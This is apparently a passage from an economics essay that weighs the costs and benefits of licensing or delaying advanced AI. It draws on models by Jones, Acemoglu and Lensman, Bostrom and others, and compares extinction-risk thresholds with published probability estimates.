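In Jones's 2023 model, a society decides how long to keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

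growth / risk > value of a year of life / yearly consumption

The left side starts at 10 and the right side at 6, so the society carries on. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable relative to it, until the right side also reaches 10.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should use it for 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and they have run a one in three risk that everybody dies. If satisfaction instead has an upper limit, as it does with a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

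Jones's rule implies its own threshold for annual extinction risk, one sixth of the growth rate. Growth of 10% justifies a risk of up to 1.7% a year, and growth of 1% justifies only 0.17%. The same ratio applies when a licence gives up some growth to reduce the risk. A licence that slowed growth by 0.1 percentage points would have to cut annual extinction risk by at least 0.017 percentage points to be justified.

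Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and his model assumes no growth without AI. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include growth from other sources and found that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. But Jones also finds that if AI helps people live longer, even highly risk-averse people should accept much larger risks, because they are then trading lives for lives.

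### How much is it worth spending?

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development continues and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The baseline has a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is high because, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

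He then ran 10 million simulations with different risks, values of life and returns to spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

The middle-case licence would cost about 0.5% of American output a year, and the high-case one 8%. If the catastrophe is extinction and efficacy is 10%, the middle-case licence is worth its cost when the risk is at least about 0.6% over a decade, which is below Jones's baseline of 1%. Under the same assumptions, the threshold for the high-case licence is about 19%. His results support spending a lot on safety in general, but an expensive licence that removed little risk would be a bad use of that money even for someone who accepted every other number in his model.

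### Acemoglu and Lensman on adopting slowly

Jones's society knows the risk from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it learns about the risk over time. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability that the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. A planner should move a sector to the new technology only when

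gain from switching now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

As time passes without a disaster, the planner grows more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose the chance that it is disastrous starts at 20%, and that if it is, this would become apparent at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster.

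Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Likewise, if *L* rises in proportion to the value of AI, the indirect costs and the losses grow together, and p* hardly changes. The 75-fold effect of AI's value in the second table depends on holding the catastrophe's size fixed.

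In the model, the planner learns just as quickly while waiting as when people are using the technology. But if people discover dangers mainly by using a system, as they often do with drugs and software, a delay postpones some of the learning too. The argument also depends on being unable to switch back, which fits an open-weight model better than one the developer can withdraw.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector could bring about the ideal pace of adoption. Where such taxes aren't possible, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most harmful uses until the risk has fallen. A ban like this would cost less than delaying every use of a model, but it wouldn't stop a model from escaping its developer.

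### The deaths that a delay would fail to prevent

Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay is harmful. He counts only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everybody is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

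Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while research makes the launch safer. According to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the initial risk is 5%, it is best to launch immediately, and if it is 50%, the best wait is more than nine years.

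The eight-month figure depends heavily on the death rate. Waiting another year makes sense if that year's research reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die. From a starting risk of 20%, a year's research removes about two percentage points. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that gives the right average remaining life, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. But at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Using that rate in his formula gives a wait of about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is much longer than eight months.

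In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once people have a finished system to study. Unless the risk is very high, it is usually best to pause at that point, for between a few months and a little over a year. That favours a release licence over a training licence.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, including rules that add paperwork without reducing the risk and work moving to less careful countries.

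### Whose lives count?

Suppose a licence delays a system that would end all deaths by three months. About 15 million people die during the delay, the same expected number of deaths as a 0.19% chance of killing everyone alive. If the licence removes a tenth of the extinction risk, the total (not annual) risk from the launch has to be more than 1.9% for the licence to save lives on balance. If the system would prevent only 1% of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.019%. Current frontier models are far closer to preventing 1% of deaths than all of them, so the number of lives lost to a delay depends on how soon AI transforms medicine.

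Counting future people lowers the threshold, because extinction would prevent their lives and a three-month delay would not. Jones includes one future generation as large as the present one and values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss from extinction and raises optimal safety spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. In the three-month example, the threshold falls from 1.9% to 0.6%. With a hundred such generations, it would be 0.009%, and the cost of delay would barely matter.

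But delay can also threaten future generations, because superintelligence might protect people from engineered viruses or nuclear war. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk only if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove them. A three-month delay then adds a 0.025% risk of extinction, so a licence that causes this delay and removes 10% of the AI risk lowers the total risk only if the AI risk is above 0.25%. This threshold is the same however many future generations count, because their value appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

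Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object to basing government policy on concern for future generations because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The table of thresholds partly supports this view, since the middle case needs an annual extinction risk of only 0.02% to 0.06% without counting anybody unborn. The support is much weaker if the worst realistic catastrophe would kill a million people.

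### How the thresholds compare with published probabilities

Published probabilities usually cover decades, or no stated period, so the table converts them to annual rates.

| Estimate | Stated probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on existential risk, 2008 | 5% that superintelligence kills a billion people before 2100 | 0.06% |
| More than 2,500 AI researchers, 2024 | Median of 5% or 10% for existential risk, depending on the question | 0.26% or 0.53% if spread over 20 years, 0.05% or 0.11% over a century |
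| Jones's baseline, 2025 | 1% chance of extinction over about a decade | 0.1% |

The 2008 figure comes from a report by Sandberg and Bostrom that *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) cites. A billion deaths is roughly an eighth of the world's population, so the closest rows in the threshold table are those for 34 million American deaths. At 0.06% a year, only the low-case licence would be worthwhile.

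Respondents to the 2024 survey by Katja Grace and her co-authors, which Jones cites, were estimating existential risk, so the last two rows apply. If they meant the next 20 years, the middle-case licence passes easily. If they meant the next century, it passes at the lower median of 5% only when efficacy is 30%. The high-case licence fails on every estimate in the table, though the mean answer was above 10% and some respondents must have given figures high enough to support it.

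These probabilities also aren't quite the *p* in the formula, which assumes no licence. Respondents may have expected governments to regulate AI before it became most dangerous. If so, their estimates are too low for this purpose. A survey could avoid the problem by asking for two probabilities over a fixed period, one with a specified licence and one without. The difference would also estimate how much risk respondents expect the licence to remove.
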